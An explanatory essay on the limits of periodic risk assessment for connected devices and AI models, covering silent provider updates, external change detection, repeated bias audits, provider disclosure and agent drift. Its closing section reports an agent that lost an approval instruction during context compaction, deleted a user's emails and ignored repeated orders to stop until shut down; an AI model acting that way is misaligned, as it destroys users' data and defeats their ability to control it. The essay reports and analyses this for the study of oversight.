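# Why periodic risk assessment struggles with opaque, autonomous systems that change over time

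## What a periodic risk assessment is and what it assumes

A risk assessment tries to identify what could go wrong with a system, how likely that is and how much harm it would do. Organisations use it to decide whether to put a system into service, which protections to pay for and which risks to accept. Many do periodic assessments, repeating the exercise at fixed intervals, such as every quarter or year, and relying on the latest result in between. This suits a system that changes little between assessments. It works much less well when components are added or removed, when outsiders can alter the system, or when nobody fully understands how it works. Security researchers described this problem in 2017 and 2018 for networks of connected devices, and it now also applies to AI models and the software that acts on their output.

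The vocabulary comes from computer security. An asset is anything of value to the organisation, such as a machine, a customer database or a reputation. A threat is an action or event that could harm an asset, whether on purpose (a thief copies the database) or by accident (a clerk deletes it). A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat cause harm. Likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, impact is how bad it would be, and risk combines the two.

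There are different ways to combine likelihood and impact. WaTech's *Information Security Risk Assessment Standard* (2024), which applies to Washington State agencies, has assessors rate each from 1 to 5 and multiply the two ratings. Suppose the failure of a factory controller would stop production. The assessor rates the impact at 5 and, because the controller has no outside connection, the likelihood at 2, which gives a risk score of 10 out of 25. If a technician later puts the same controller online so that a supplier can service it remotely, the likelihood might rise to 4 and the score to 20.

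### The assessment cycle

The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is one of the best-known descriptions of the process. NIST published it for federal agencies and encouraged private firms to use it too. The process has four steps: prepare, conduct, communicate and maintain.

To prepare, the assessor writes down the assessment's purpose, scope, assumptions, information sources and scoring method. Setting the scope means drawing a system boundary, which separates what counts as part of the system from what does not, and deciding how long the results will remain valid. For example, NIST says that when an assessment supports the use of a substitute security control, its results may be relevant only until the next release of the product that supplies the control.

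To conduct the assessment, the assessor lists the sources of threat (attackers, human error, equipment failure, natural disaster) and the events each could cause. The assessor then looks for vulnerabilities and for background conditions that raise or lower the odds of harm, such as a building on a flood plain or a machine with no network connection. To judge likelihood, the assessor estimates the chance that an event starts within a stated period, perhaps six months or a year, and the chance that it does damage once it has started. Adding an estimate of impact allows the assessor to rank the risks. Communicating the assessment means giving decision-makers the ranking and the evidence behind it. Maintaining it means monitoring the factors on which the scores depended and revising the assessment when they change.

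Because of that last step, the standard method involves more than a single assessment each year. NIST writes that risk assessments "are not simply one-time activities", and tells organisations to decide both how often to update them and what circumstances call for an update. The current text of the companion catalogue of security controls, copied in grokify's *RA*, likewise requires an update at a frequency the organisation sets or when significant changes occur.

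In practice, organisations seem to assess risk mainly on a schedule. *Security risk assessment in Internet of Things systems* (Nurse, Creese and De Roure, 2017) lists the NIST guide among several methods that organisations apply periodically, and attributes this to a lack of rigorous methods for assessing risk as it changes. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST's later guidance on system plans looks to dashboards to reduce reliance on "static, point-in-time documentation". A point-in-time assessment describes a system only as it was when examined, so an organisation that reviews risk yearly without updating the assessment in between has only a series of such descriptions.

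### Four assumptions

Keeping an assessment up to date is harder than the NIST guide suggests. For an assessment to stay usable between reviews, or for someone to repair it when it does not, the system must change little from one review to the next, the assessor must know where the system ends and be able to understand how it works, and somebody must be able to foresee what a change to it will do. NIST does not list these conditions as assumptions, but they follow from what each step of the assessment requires.

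The most obvious assumption is that the system will stay much the same until the next assessment. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of a damaging break-in over the next year at one in twenty. That estimate applies to a particular collection of machines and connections. If the owner replaces half of the machines and connections in March, the estimate is out of date, but it may remain on file until December.

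The boundary matters because most of the work is making lists, and assessors need a rule for what to include. An older wording of the risk assessment control, which STIG Viewer reproduces, calls clearly defined boundaries "a prerequisite for effective risk assessments". The current wording omits that sentence, but assessors are still expected to consider contractors, service providers and other outside parties, which is hard to do without knowing who they are.

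NIST expects the assessor of a single system to use information about its design, its technologies, its surroundings and its dependence on other systems and shared services. Assessors find vulnerabilities by studying how the system works. If a component is sealed, they can test it from outside and see what breaks, but they cannot say much about cases the tests did not cover.

Periodic risk assessment also assumes, less obviously, that an organisation can foresee the effects of a change. NIST tells organisations to revisit an assessment after significant changes but lets them define "significant". Someone therefore has to predict what a change will do before deciding whether to reassess the system, and if they underestimate its effects, the change may not trigger a review. Updating an assessment after changes makes it less dependent on the system staying the same, but more dependent on the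 other assumptions. For example, an organisation that does not know where its system ends can miss a change that should have prompted an update.

### Connected devices

The Internet of Things consists of physical objects, from factory sensors to office displays, that carry software and communicate over networks. Nurse and colleagues (2017) argue that existing methods of risk assessment fail for such systems. The number of devices can grow or shrink quickly, connections form for one task and then dissolve, and the participants may include people, machines and other companies' systems. Nurse and colleagues derive four failures of existing methods from these properties. They argue from how the systems behave and do not measure how badly any real assessment did.

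They first discuss the failure of periodic review. They concede that in any system an assessment can miss a risk or a needed reassessment can fail to happen, but they argue that the problem is greater with connected devices because a new system is very likely to emerge between two reviews. An assessor would therefore have to anticipate systems that do not exist yet, which current methods typically do not require.

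Changing boundaries cause a related failure, because people must manage risk in a fast-moving system with limited knowledge of what is in it. Nurse and colleagues suggest that assessors may have to start from possible harms, without full details of the system's parts. They acknowledge that this method would at first identify many more potential risks, most of which would never materialise, and that assessors would face accusations of scaremongering.

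They also describe the "glue" that joins the components together. It includes communication protocols, the process by which devices find and bind to each other, and the inner workings of each device, because the way one device processes its data determines what the next one receives. Someone who can predict how inputs become outputs along that chain can try to exploit it. By their account, no assessment practice in 2017 considered the glue.

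The remaining failure is that assessors can miss harm to others, because they ordinarily treat an asset as something to protect and ask what its owner would lose. In 2016 attackers took over large numbers of internet-connected devices and used them to send a flood of traffic to Dyn, a company whose service helped browsers find sites such as Twitter, Spotify and Reddit. The owner of a hijacked camera may have lost almost nothing. An assessment based on the owner's losses would have rated the risk low, because nearly all the damage fell outside the assessment's boundary.

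Nurse, Radanliev and colleagues (2018), in *If you can't understand it, you can't properly assess it!*, illustrate these failures with a factory where sensors and machines feed the cloud services that run production. At Time 0, an assessor lists the devices and services, works through the threats and scores the risks. By Time 1, perhaps only hours or days later, the system contains more devices, and an outside firm, Organisation E, has joined it to provide machine parts or to support equipment on site. These changes need not result from a mistake, because the system is designed to adapt in this way. But if reviews are quarterly and the change comes on the third day, the factory runs for nearly three months on an assessment that omits Organisation E.

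Timing explains only part of the gap. At Time 0 the assessor may have had no way to know which components the system would take in while running. Asking Organisation E may not help either, because a partner can refuse to share details that would expose its own weaknesses. An attacker who learned how the cloud services locate and call the devices could work out where to strike to disrupt the whole operation, and an inventory of machines would not show this. A monthly review would catch the new devices sooner, but it would not make Organisation E more willing to share details.

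### What practitioners said

In the same 2018 paper, Nurse and colleagues tried to check the argument against industry experience. They recruited professionals through their own contacts and those contacts' contacts (snowball sampling), then filtered them for expertise. They held two workshops and one interview, most an hour long. All the participants worked for medium-to-large technology companies. Two weeks beforehand, the researchers sent each participant a briefing document setting out the four failures and asked them to reflect on it critically. In the sessions, the researchers put forward hypotheses that restated those failures.

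A study of this kind can show that some experienced people share a worry and how they describe it, but not how common the worry is. The paper omits the number of participants, who came from one network of acquaintances and had read the researchers' case before giving their opinions. No one compared a periodic assessment with what later went wrong in the system it covered. Nurse and colleagues describe several of their hypotheses as confirmed, which is a stronger claim than the design can support. The most useful results are probably those where the participants added something to the briefing or were unenthusiastic about it.

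They agreed with the briefing about periodic review, and one said the problem of working out which devices attackers could compromise changes daily. They also said that smaller firms tend to treat security as a level to reach, after which the job is done, and that some companies assess risk mainly because a regulation requires it. If that is right, part of the trouble with periodic assessment comes from organisations rather than technology, because a yearly review suits those that want to be finished with security for the year.

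Participants complained most strongly about opacity. Some called connected devices "black boxes" because a company puts them on its network but has no control over their software, and knows only as much about what they are doing as the manufacturer chooses to share. The speaker whose remark gave the paper its title added that people who change a system they do not understand cannot appreciate the implications, and called this a common problem in software engineering generally. An up-to-date list of devices would therefore not be enough, because someone would also have to track how the underlying systems change and how each change affects the rest. Participants noted that the people best placed to know may have left the company, or may work for an outside firm that offers little support.

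The participants had less to say about glue and attack platforms. Most thought both deserved some consideration, but they could not see how current techniques would handle the glue. One participant mentioned models of how a compromise in one system could spread to others, but added that listing all the possible effects quickly becomes difficult.

Practitioners disagreed with the researchers most clearly about automation. The 2017 article had anticipated a need for automated and continuous assessment, but practitioners thought full automation unfeasible, partly because these systems include people, who are hard to model, and partly because assessing risk takes human experience. They also distrusted the numbers for likelihood and impact that an automated method needs, because such numbers are often precise without being accurate. Even with good numbers for each device, they were unsure how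 to combine risks at different levels of detail into one figure for the whole system. Some did see a place for computer assistance, such as software that maps the devices on a network and checks which security patches each one has. The objections to full automation deserve weight because they ran against what the researchers had hoped to build, but they are the views of a few people in 2018 about the tools of that time.

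Some participants wanted companies to assess risk jointly across a supply chain. In the factory example, Organisation E would then contribute to the assessment. Nurse and colleagues say this could let weaker firms draw on pooled resources and give everyone a fuller view of the risks. But they also note that companies are reluctant to share risk data outside rigid contracts, and that earlier attempts had little success except among firms with close, lasting ties. One participant instead proposed assuming that anything leaving the organisation is already compromised. This approach doesn't require a partner's cooperation, but it could slow down the exchanges that make connected systems useful.

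### AI models and agents

The AI models discussed here are programs whose behaviour comes mainly from weights, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, rather than from rules written by engineers. Many organisations that use such a model never hold a copy of it. The provider runs the model, and the organisation's software sends it requests and receives responses through an interface called an API. An AI agent is a system built on a model that uses tools to take actions, such as searching files or running code, over many steps with little human direction.

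Opaque, autonomous systems strain all four assumptions. The system may change between assessments, because the provider can alter the weights, often without an announcement. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) lists such updates among the things that can shift risk between planned releases, along with changes to an agent's tools, changes to its easily edited prompts, and the information it accumulates as it runs. The system's boundary is hard to draw, because an agent selects its tools during a task and so determines which data it touches. Even the record of what an agent may do is spread across prompt templates, tool lists, API permissions, memory settings and several other places (*AgentRiskBOM*, 2026). The system's workings are hard to inspect, since the customer usually cannot see the weights and could not work out the model's behaviour from them anyway. The effects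 of a change are also hard to foresee. A reviewer can compare old and new versions of ordinary code line by line, but a new version of a model can behave differently on every input, and no such comparison is available.

Testing can make up for some of this. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a scheme in which the questions of a risk assessment become repeated test runs with the model, prompt and tools fixed. Fixing them makes the results interpretable but also limits the results to that configuration.

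According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), conventional risk management requires a full list of a system's activities before deployment, which is not possible for a general-purpose agent, and many agent projects never get past the experimental stage because assessors will not approve behaviour they cannot characterise. The usual response is to restrict what the agent may do until it fits a traditional assessment. This helps considerably, since an agent with three permitted tools and no memory is far easier to assess than one with free access to a company's network. But restricting the agent's tools does not prevent changes to the underlying model, which another party owns.

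## Changes made by the provider behind an unchanged model name

Software that uses a model through an API includes the model's name in every request. The response depends on both the model and the software and hardware around it, and the provider can change any part of that surrounding system without changing the name. Customers still tend to treat the name like a part number, expecting the same name to get them the same product.

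### What a provider can change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort these changes by layer. The provider can change the model itself by training it further, replacing it with a smaller model trained to imitate it (distillation), or storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save money (quantization). The provider can also change the system around the model. It can rewrite the system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent with every request, or alter the filters that block certain requests and responses. It can also change which tools and documents the model can use, how much computation goes into an answer, and the routing rules that decide which server or model handles a request. Behaviour can also differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not.

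Abraham and Bucknall define a silent update as a change that materially affects users' experience and that the provider does not publicly disclose. Such an update can leave the model's weights unchanged. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached people using xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

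An API user receives only text, some metadata and perhaps a model name, which the provider fills in. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose responses disclosed the route a request had taken. Comparing answers by eye is also of little help in detecting changes, because models normally generate text partly at random, so an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question.

Some model names are aliases, which by design point to whichever version the provider currently recommends. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat, for example, went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A careful customer therefore asks for a snapshot identifier such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, which is meant to refer to one fixed version.

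Even a snapshot identifier does not guarantee that the system behind it stays the same. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examines the documentation and contracts of five providers and one hosting company. Of the six, Anthropic made the firmest promise to keep a named version the same, but the promise excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. In July 2026, Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. OpenAI tells customers that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year and that this can change the same model's output.

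### Three bugs at Anthropic

Providers can also change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In April 2024, some users complained that Anthropic's Claude 3 had got worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that tens of thousands of identical servers loaded the model unchanged from a static file, and that he saw nowhere that drift could happen (statement reposted by the software developer Willison, 2024).

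In August and September 2025, three bugs in the infrastructure running Claude's model file caused performance problems. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's technical report. By then Anthropic was running Claude on three kinds of hardware, each with its own optimisations.

One bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A misconfiguration on another set of servers corrupted the output of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for four days, and of Sonnet 4 for just over a week. The third bug was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the hardware. It interfered with the step that picks the most probable next words, and it affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

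Anthropic had full access to the weights, servers and logs, but still needed weeks to work out what was wrong. Its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), dates the routing bug from 5 August to 4 September. In the log, Anthropic thanks users for reports that helped isolate the faults. Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to one cause. According to The Decoder, Anthropic admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

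If a customer had assessed Sonnet 4 in July and again in October, both assessments would have described a system that was working normally. Neither would have recorded that, for one hour in between, about one request in six was misrouted. A review triggered by changes would not have helped, because nobody knew the system had changed.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from March and April 2026 to three changes in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, which it announced inside the product. It also shipped a caching change with a bug that made the agent repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, and added a line to the system prompt telling the model to write less. That line had passed several weeks of internal tests, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set, one evaluation showed a 3%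 drop. None of the three changes affected the API, so a customer testing the underlying model there would have seen no decline while Claude Code users got worse results.

### Detecting a change from outside

The best-known early attempt to measure such changes is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou. They put the same questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023, and found large differences in how the models handled mathematics, code and sensitive topics. Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had got worse, but the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that a model's behaviour can change without any loss of capability. The June version of GPT-4 tended to put formatting marks around its code, which the test counted as a failure because the code would not run with the marks included. The study also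 compared versions that OpenAI openly distinguished, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, so it is weak evidence about changes behind a fixed name.

Chauvin and colleagues wanted a test cheap enough to run every hour. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and then picks one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities along with the chosen token. These log probabilities contain much more information than the text does, since a slight change to the weights could move the probability of a reply's first word from 0.62 to 0.60 without changing the word. They also vary when the model hasn't changed, because servers process requests in varying batches and on different machines, so the test has to distinguish a real change from this variation.

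It works by sending the single letter "x" and asking for one token in reply. The tester does this several times on one date and the same number of times on another. For each token that turns up, the tester averages its log probability on each date and takes the size of the difference. The test statistic S is the average of those differences over all n tokens:

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

Here aᵢ is the average log probability of token i on the first date and bᵢ is its average on the second. If one token's average moved from −0.2 to −0.5 and another's from −1.9 to −1.3, the differences would be 0.3 and 0.6, and S would be 0.45. APIs return only the top few tokens, so a token can be missing from some responses. The tester then fills in the lowest log probability in that response, because the missing token's cannot be higher.

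To judge whether S is large, the tester runs a permutation test. The tester pools the responses from both dates, splits them at random into two groups of equal size, computes S again, and repeats this many times. If the system has not changed, the dates are arbitrary labels, and a random split should often produce an S as large as the real one. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least that large. A very small p-value indicates that something changed.

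Chauvin and colleagues tested log-probability tracking on five open models, whose weights anyone can download. They made 58 altered versions of each model by training it a little further, deleting some of its weights or adding random noise. They scored this method and rival methods by how well each separated altered models from unaltered ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915. Comparing accuracy on 100 algebra questions scored 0.878, and comparing longer responses to 25 prompts scored 0.670.

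The uncertainty ranges of the two most accurate methods overlap, so the gain in accuracy over the algebra questions may be small. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, compared with $332 with the algebra questions and $146 with the longer responses.

Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million responses. An endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Nobody outside the companies knew when real changes had occurred, so the researchers set a strict threshold. They compared neighbouring blocks of 24 hourly responses and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints.

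| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0.0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
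| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The overall rate is a little under one change per endpoint per year. Several individual rates are based on one or two changes and could easily have been different. OpenAI's rate of zero is more informative because about six changes would have been expected at the average rate. Anthropic and Google are not in the table because the method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned.

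Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, though hosts of such models also supplied most of the endpoints. A customer might expect these models to be the most stable, because the host is serving a published file.

Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about some of the earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not answer. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. None of this confirms a particular change, but the threshold was high enough that ordinary variation is unlikely to explain many of the suspected changes.

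For a risk assessor, the method's main limit is that it detects a change without showing whether the change matters for risk. It cannot distinguish retraining from a new graphics driver. In one of the 37 cases, at Chutes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to them changed, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the system splits text into tokens. More worryingly, the method could miss a change that does matter. Adding a filter that blocks only questions about explosives would probably not change the reply to "x", and removing an old one might not either. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that some changes can escape a test of the first token, though they expect these to be rare. They present the method as a cheap way to detect when a proper investigation is needed.

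Providers can also interfere with the one-token test. They could recognise the test requests and answer them consistently, although they would risk embarrassment if someone noticed. The test became impossible for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter in September 2025, when OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output, possibly for unrelated reasons.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by the same group, removes the need for log probabilities. The researchers look for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most probable first word. With the model's randomness at its minimum, an ordinary prompt produces the same first token every time, and a slight change to the weights makes no visible difference. On a tied prompt, the model alternates between two tokens, and a slight change is often enough to make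 one of them disappear. The researchers prove that as the randomness approaches zero, a small change becomes almost undetectable on ordinary prompts and ever easier to detect on tied ones. They found tied prompts for roughly three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched.

A later study checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes, a faster rate than in the first study, though the endpoints and the threshold were different. One of the eight matched an entry in a public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion parameters. The match is useful because the first study had no confirmed change to compare its alarms with. Any assessment of the smaller model would have been of little use for judging its replacement.

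### The same bias audit, three times

The only way to learn whether a change affects an assessment's result is to repeat the assessment. Facchini did this with a bias audit. The question matters legally in New York City, where employers who use automated hiring tools must commission a bias audit and can rely on the result for up to a year.

Facchini had models act as a venture capitalist, read a start-up pitch, and decide whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The name suggested a gender and one of six origins, and the university was either elite (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or not. Facchini ran every combination 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls for each model and pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, adding five more pitches in the last round, and made 248,400 calls in all.

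Only one of the four models from 2025, the snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it the same prompts, byte for byte. The average amount it offered founders from elite universities above what it offered other founders fell from €16,950 in 2025 to €12,966 in 2026. As a standardised effect (Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data), this was a fall from 0.47 to 0.37. The advantage of founders with French names over those with White American names fell from a d of 0.30 to zero, and the penalties for having studied in China or Britain rather than the United States also shrank.

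The evidence that the model's biases changed is stronger for the effects taken together than for individual effects. Facchini compared nine effects between the two years, and a joint test of whether they differed more than expected by chance gave a p-value of 0.005. Testing nine effects separately makes it more likely that one will look significant by luck, so Facchini applied a correction that requires stronger evidence for each.

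The result depends on what counts as a separate observation. If each of the thousands of calls counts, the fall in the education premium remains significant after the correction (p = 0.029). But the calls used only 36 founder names, and a model may react to a particular name for reasons unrelated to gender or origin. When Facchini treated the names as the units, no single effect survived the correction, and the p-value for the education premium rose to 0.585. So there is fairly good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not enough to say with confidence which part of it did.

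The drop could also be normal variation between runs. When Facchini reran the same snapshot five weeks after the second audit, the education premium was almost unchanged at 0.38, which suggests that this model is usually steady. Over the same five weeks, the premium for Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name, and that difference did survive the strict correction. Facchini repeated each model only once and could not tell whether Claude had changed or normally varies that much. If a model's premium can move that far in five weeks through normal variation, a drop of 0.10 over a year is weaker evidence that the model changed.

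Facchini's software did not log which model version answered in 2025, and OpenAI's billing history no longer reaches back that far. The only evidence that gpt-4.1 produced the first set of answers is therefore the saved code that requested it. Facchini also formed the hypotheses about change after collecting the first two rounds of data, and describes that part of the work as a check for consistency rather than a confirmatory test.

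The tracking study raised no alarms for OpenAI, but this does not contradict these findings. The study covered part of 2025, whereas Facchini's comparison runs to September 2026, and the study's alarm threshold was high enough to miss small shifts.

The other three models from 2025 were no longer available. Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini had used to reach it. A customer who had relied on any of these would have had to switch to another model, typically the provider's newer one, which the old audit would not have described well.

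When DeepSeek replaced its model, the overall premium for founders from elite universities more than doubled. The new model funded these founders much more often than the old one had, and founders from other universities only about as often as before, so the gap in the share of founders funded rose from 7 percentage points to 33. Among founders who received money, however, the gap in the amount fell from about €30,400 to €9,400, and anyone who measured only that would have reported a large improvement. Facchini tested the two models a year apart, so the passage of time may account for some of the difference.

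Yet the direction of the bias hardly changed. All 16 runs on the original pitch, across five providers and 13 months, favoured founders from elite universities. In the last round, the premium was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and the three exceptions all involved OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Facchini suggests that models share the preference because they learn from similar data, and therefore recommends auditing whole classes of models.

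This limits what the study implies for periodic assessment. A 2025 audit finding that these models favour elite graduates would still have been correct in 2026, but an auditor who had accepted the risk because the premium was below some limit, or had designed a correction to fit its size, would have needed new measurements.

### What providers disclose

Customers could avoid much of this investigation if providers announced their changes. Providers usually announce retirements, but not far enough ahead to cover a yearly audit. OpenAI and Mistral promise six months' notice for generally available models. In the two cases where Facchini could compare policy with practice, one at each company, the actual notice was three months. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason in this case. Anthropic promises 60 days. Together AI promises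 two to three weeks for most removals and three days for redirects. Google states no minimum for its stable models.

These promises appear in documentation that the companies can edit at any time. None of the contracts Facchini read guaranteed that a model would stay the same or that the provider would announce a change. Changes to how a provider serves an existing model are even harder to track, because providers generally acknowledge them in the documents without giving dates.

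Abraham and Bucknall examined disclosure more broadly, scoring nine providers that sell access to their own models on 29 questions about topics including version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety evaluations. The average score was 16.4 out of a possible 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score, so a second scorer might have reached somewhat different totals. The scores also cover only what outsiders can see, so a low score does not show that a company changes its models often or evaluates them carelessly.

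For each of the nine providers, Abraham and Bucknall tried to trace a chain of custody from the latest safety evaluation to the model customers were using. In legal cases, a chain of custody is a record of everyone who held a piece of evidence, used to show that the item in court is the one from the scene. For a model, the evaluation must name a unique version, customers must be able to call that version, and the published method must be detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall could not complete the chain for any provider, and found no public way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the safety report.

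Seven of the nine providers publish quantitative safety results, and six compare successive versions, but they usually don't link those results to the version name that customers call. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while its API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the report does not connect the two. Anthropic came closest, since it names a fixed version that customers can call and states that it evaluated the final release. Even so, a customer has to take Anthropic's word that the weights, system prompt and filters behind that name are the ones it tested.

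Changelogs supply little of the missing information. Eight of the nine providers keep one, but they mostly record launches and prices. At most four document changes in the behaviour of existing models, and only two flag changes relevant to safety. Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague legal terms such as "material change" with specific triggers for disclosure.

Providers could easily supply some of the missing links. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the files that changes whenever the files do. Customers can keep calling an old version by its hash. They still depend on Replicate to run the version the hash identifies, but the same hash can't come to refer to a different version, whether by policy or by oversight. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts in the study that publishes the numerical precision at which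 it runs each model.

Contracts may discourage customers from running their own tests. Six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking, either outright or through clauses against building competing products, which could be read to cover it. Cohere bans it explicitly, although it scored the highest share of the points available to it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Companies probably write such clauses to stop rivals and are unlikely to use them against a bank that tests its own loan software, but an independent auditor who wants to publish a comparison of several providers has more reason to worry.

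## Systems that change themselves while in use

An AI agent can start behaving differently even if its provider changes nothing. A model's response depends on its weights and its context. The context is all the text the model receives with a request: instructions, earlier messages, documents and the results of tool use. An agent adds to its own context as it works. Many agents also save notes for later sessions, and some write their own tools or retrain their own models.

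A change that exists only in the agent's context disappears when a new session starts, and a risk assessment of the agent in its original state applies again. If the agent has saved the change in a file, a tool or the model's weights, the assessment stays wrong until someone undoes the change or reassesses the agent.

Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, calendar and shared files. Employees begin each session by telling the agent to ask before emailing anyone outside the company. On day 1, an assessor gives it a set of short tasks, each in a new session with an empty memory, and the agent asks every time. The company approves the agent and schedules the next review for day 90.

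### Long conversations

On day 5, an employee keeps one session open all morning. By noon, the instruction about outside emails is one sentence among hundreds of messages. The day 1 tests were all short, so they do not show whether the agent still follows the instruction. The assessor would need to repeat the tests late in a long session.

The evidence on how much a long conversation alone changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift levelled off. They compared three open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, against a stronger reference model, GPT-4.1. At each turn, both models received the same conversation, and the researchers measured how far apart their token probabilities were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

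D = Σ q(y) × log(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability that the reference model gives it. D is zero if the two models agree exactly. With only two possible tokens, D would be about 0.37 if the tested model gave them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the reference model gave each 0.5.

In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three bullet points in an academic style while the user asked for increasingly informal changes. In another, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a fixed goal. Over roughly eight to ten turns, the divergence fluctuated without rising steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals lowered it by 6% to 12%.

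Dongre and colleagues interpret this as a pull back towards a stable level. They fitted the equation

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

where a negative b means that a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn. The expected change is zero when the divergence equals −a/b. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which gives a level of 20.4. However, b would be about −1 even if the divergence varied at random around a constant average, because an unusually high value would usually come before a lower one. The result is therefore better evidence that drift did not build up over a few turns than that anything corrects it.

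It also covers only models without saved memory that rewrite text or play customers in short conversations. An office agent may work through hundreds of steps. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites a study by Gamage in which models became less likely to follow instructions not to do something as conversations grew longer, but kept following instructions to do something.

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) projects severe drift over longer periods, based on a simulation of 847 workflows in which several agents cooperate. Rath scored the workflows' stability from 0 to 1 on an index of 12 measures, such as the consistency of the agents' answers and their use of tools. The score fell below 0.85 after a median of 73 interactions, with the middle half of cases between 52 and 114. The simulated drift then accelerated, and badly drifted workflows completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable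 ones. When simulated drift begins, and whether it speeds up or levels off, depends on how the modeller built the simulation, so the figure of 73 interactions is not a sound basis for choosing a review date.

### Instructions lost in summaries

On day 20, the employee asks the agent to sort through a year of correspondence with suppliers. The text no longer fits in the context window, the maximum amount a model can take in at once. Many agents handle this through compaction, in which a model summarises the earlier part of the session and the summary replaces the original. The summary might record what the agent has done and what remains but omit the instruction to ask before emailing outsiders, in which case the agent would continue working without that instruction.

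Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, reported a case like this in February 2026. Yue had asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for approval. According to Yue's account, which Willison (2026) reposted, this had worked well on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. It started deleting emails and continued after Yue told it several times to stop. Yue reportedly had to shut it down on the host computer (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1542*, 2026). The cause is not certain. Yue had also tried to remove every instruction telling the agent to be proactive, and may have missed one, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

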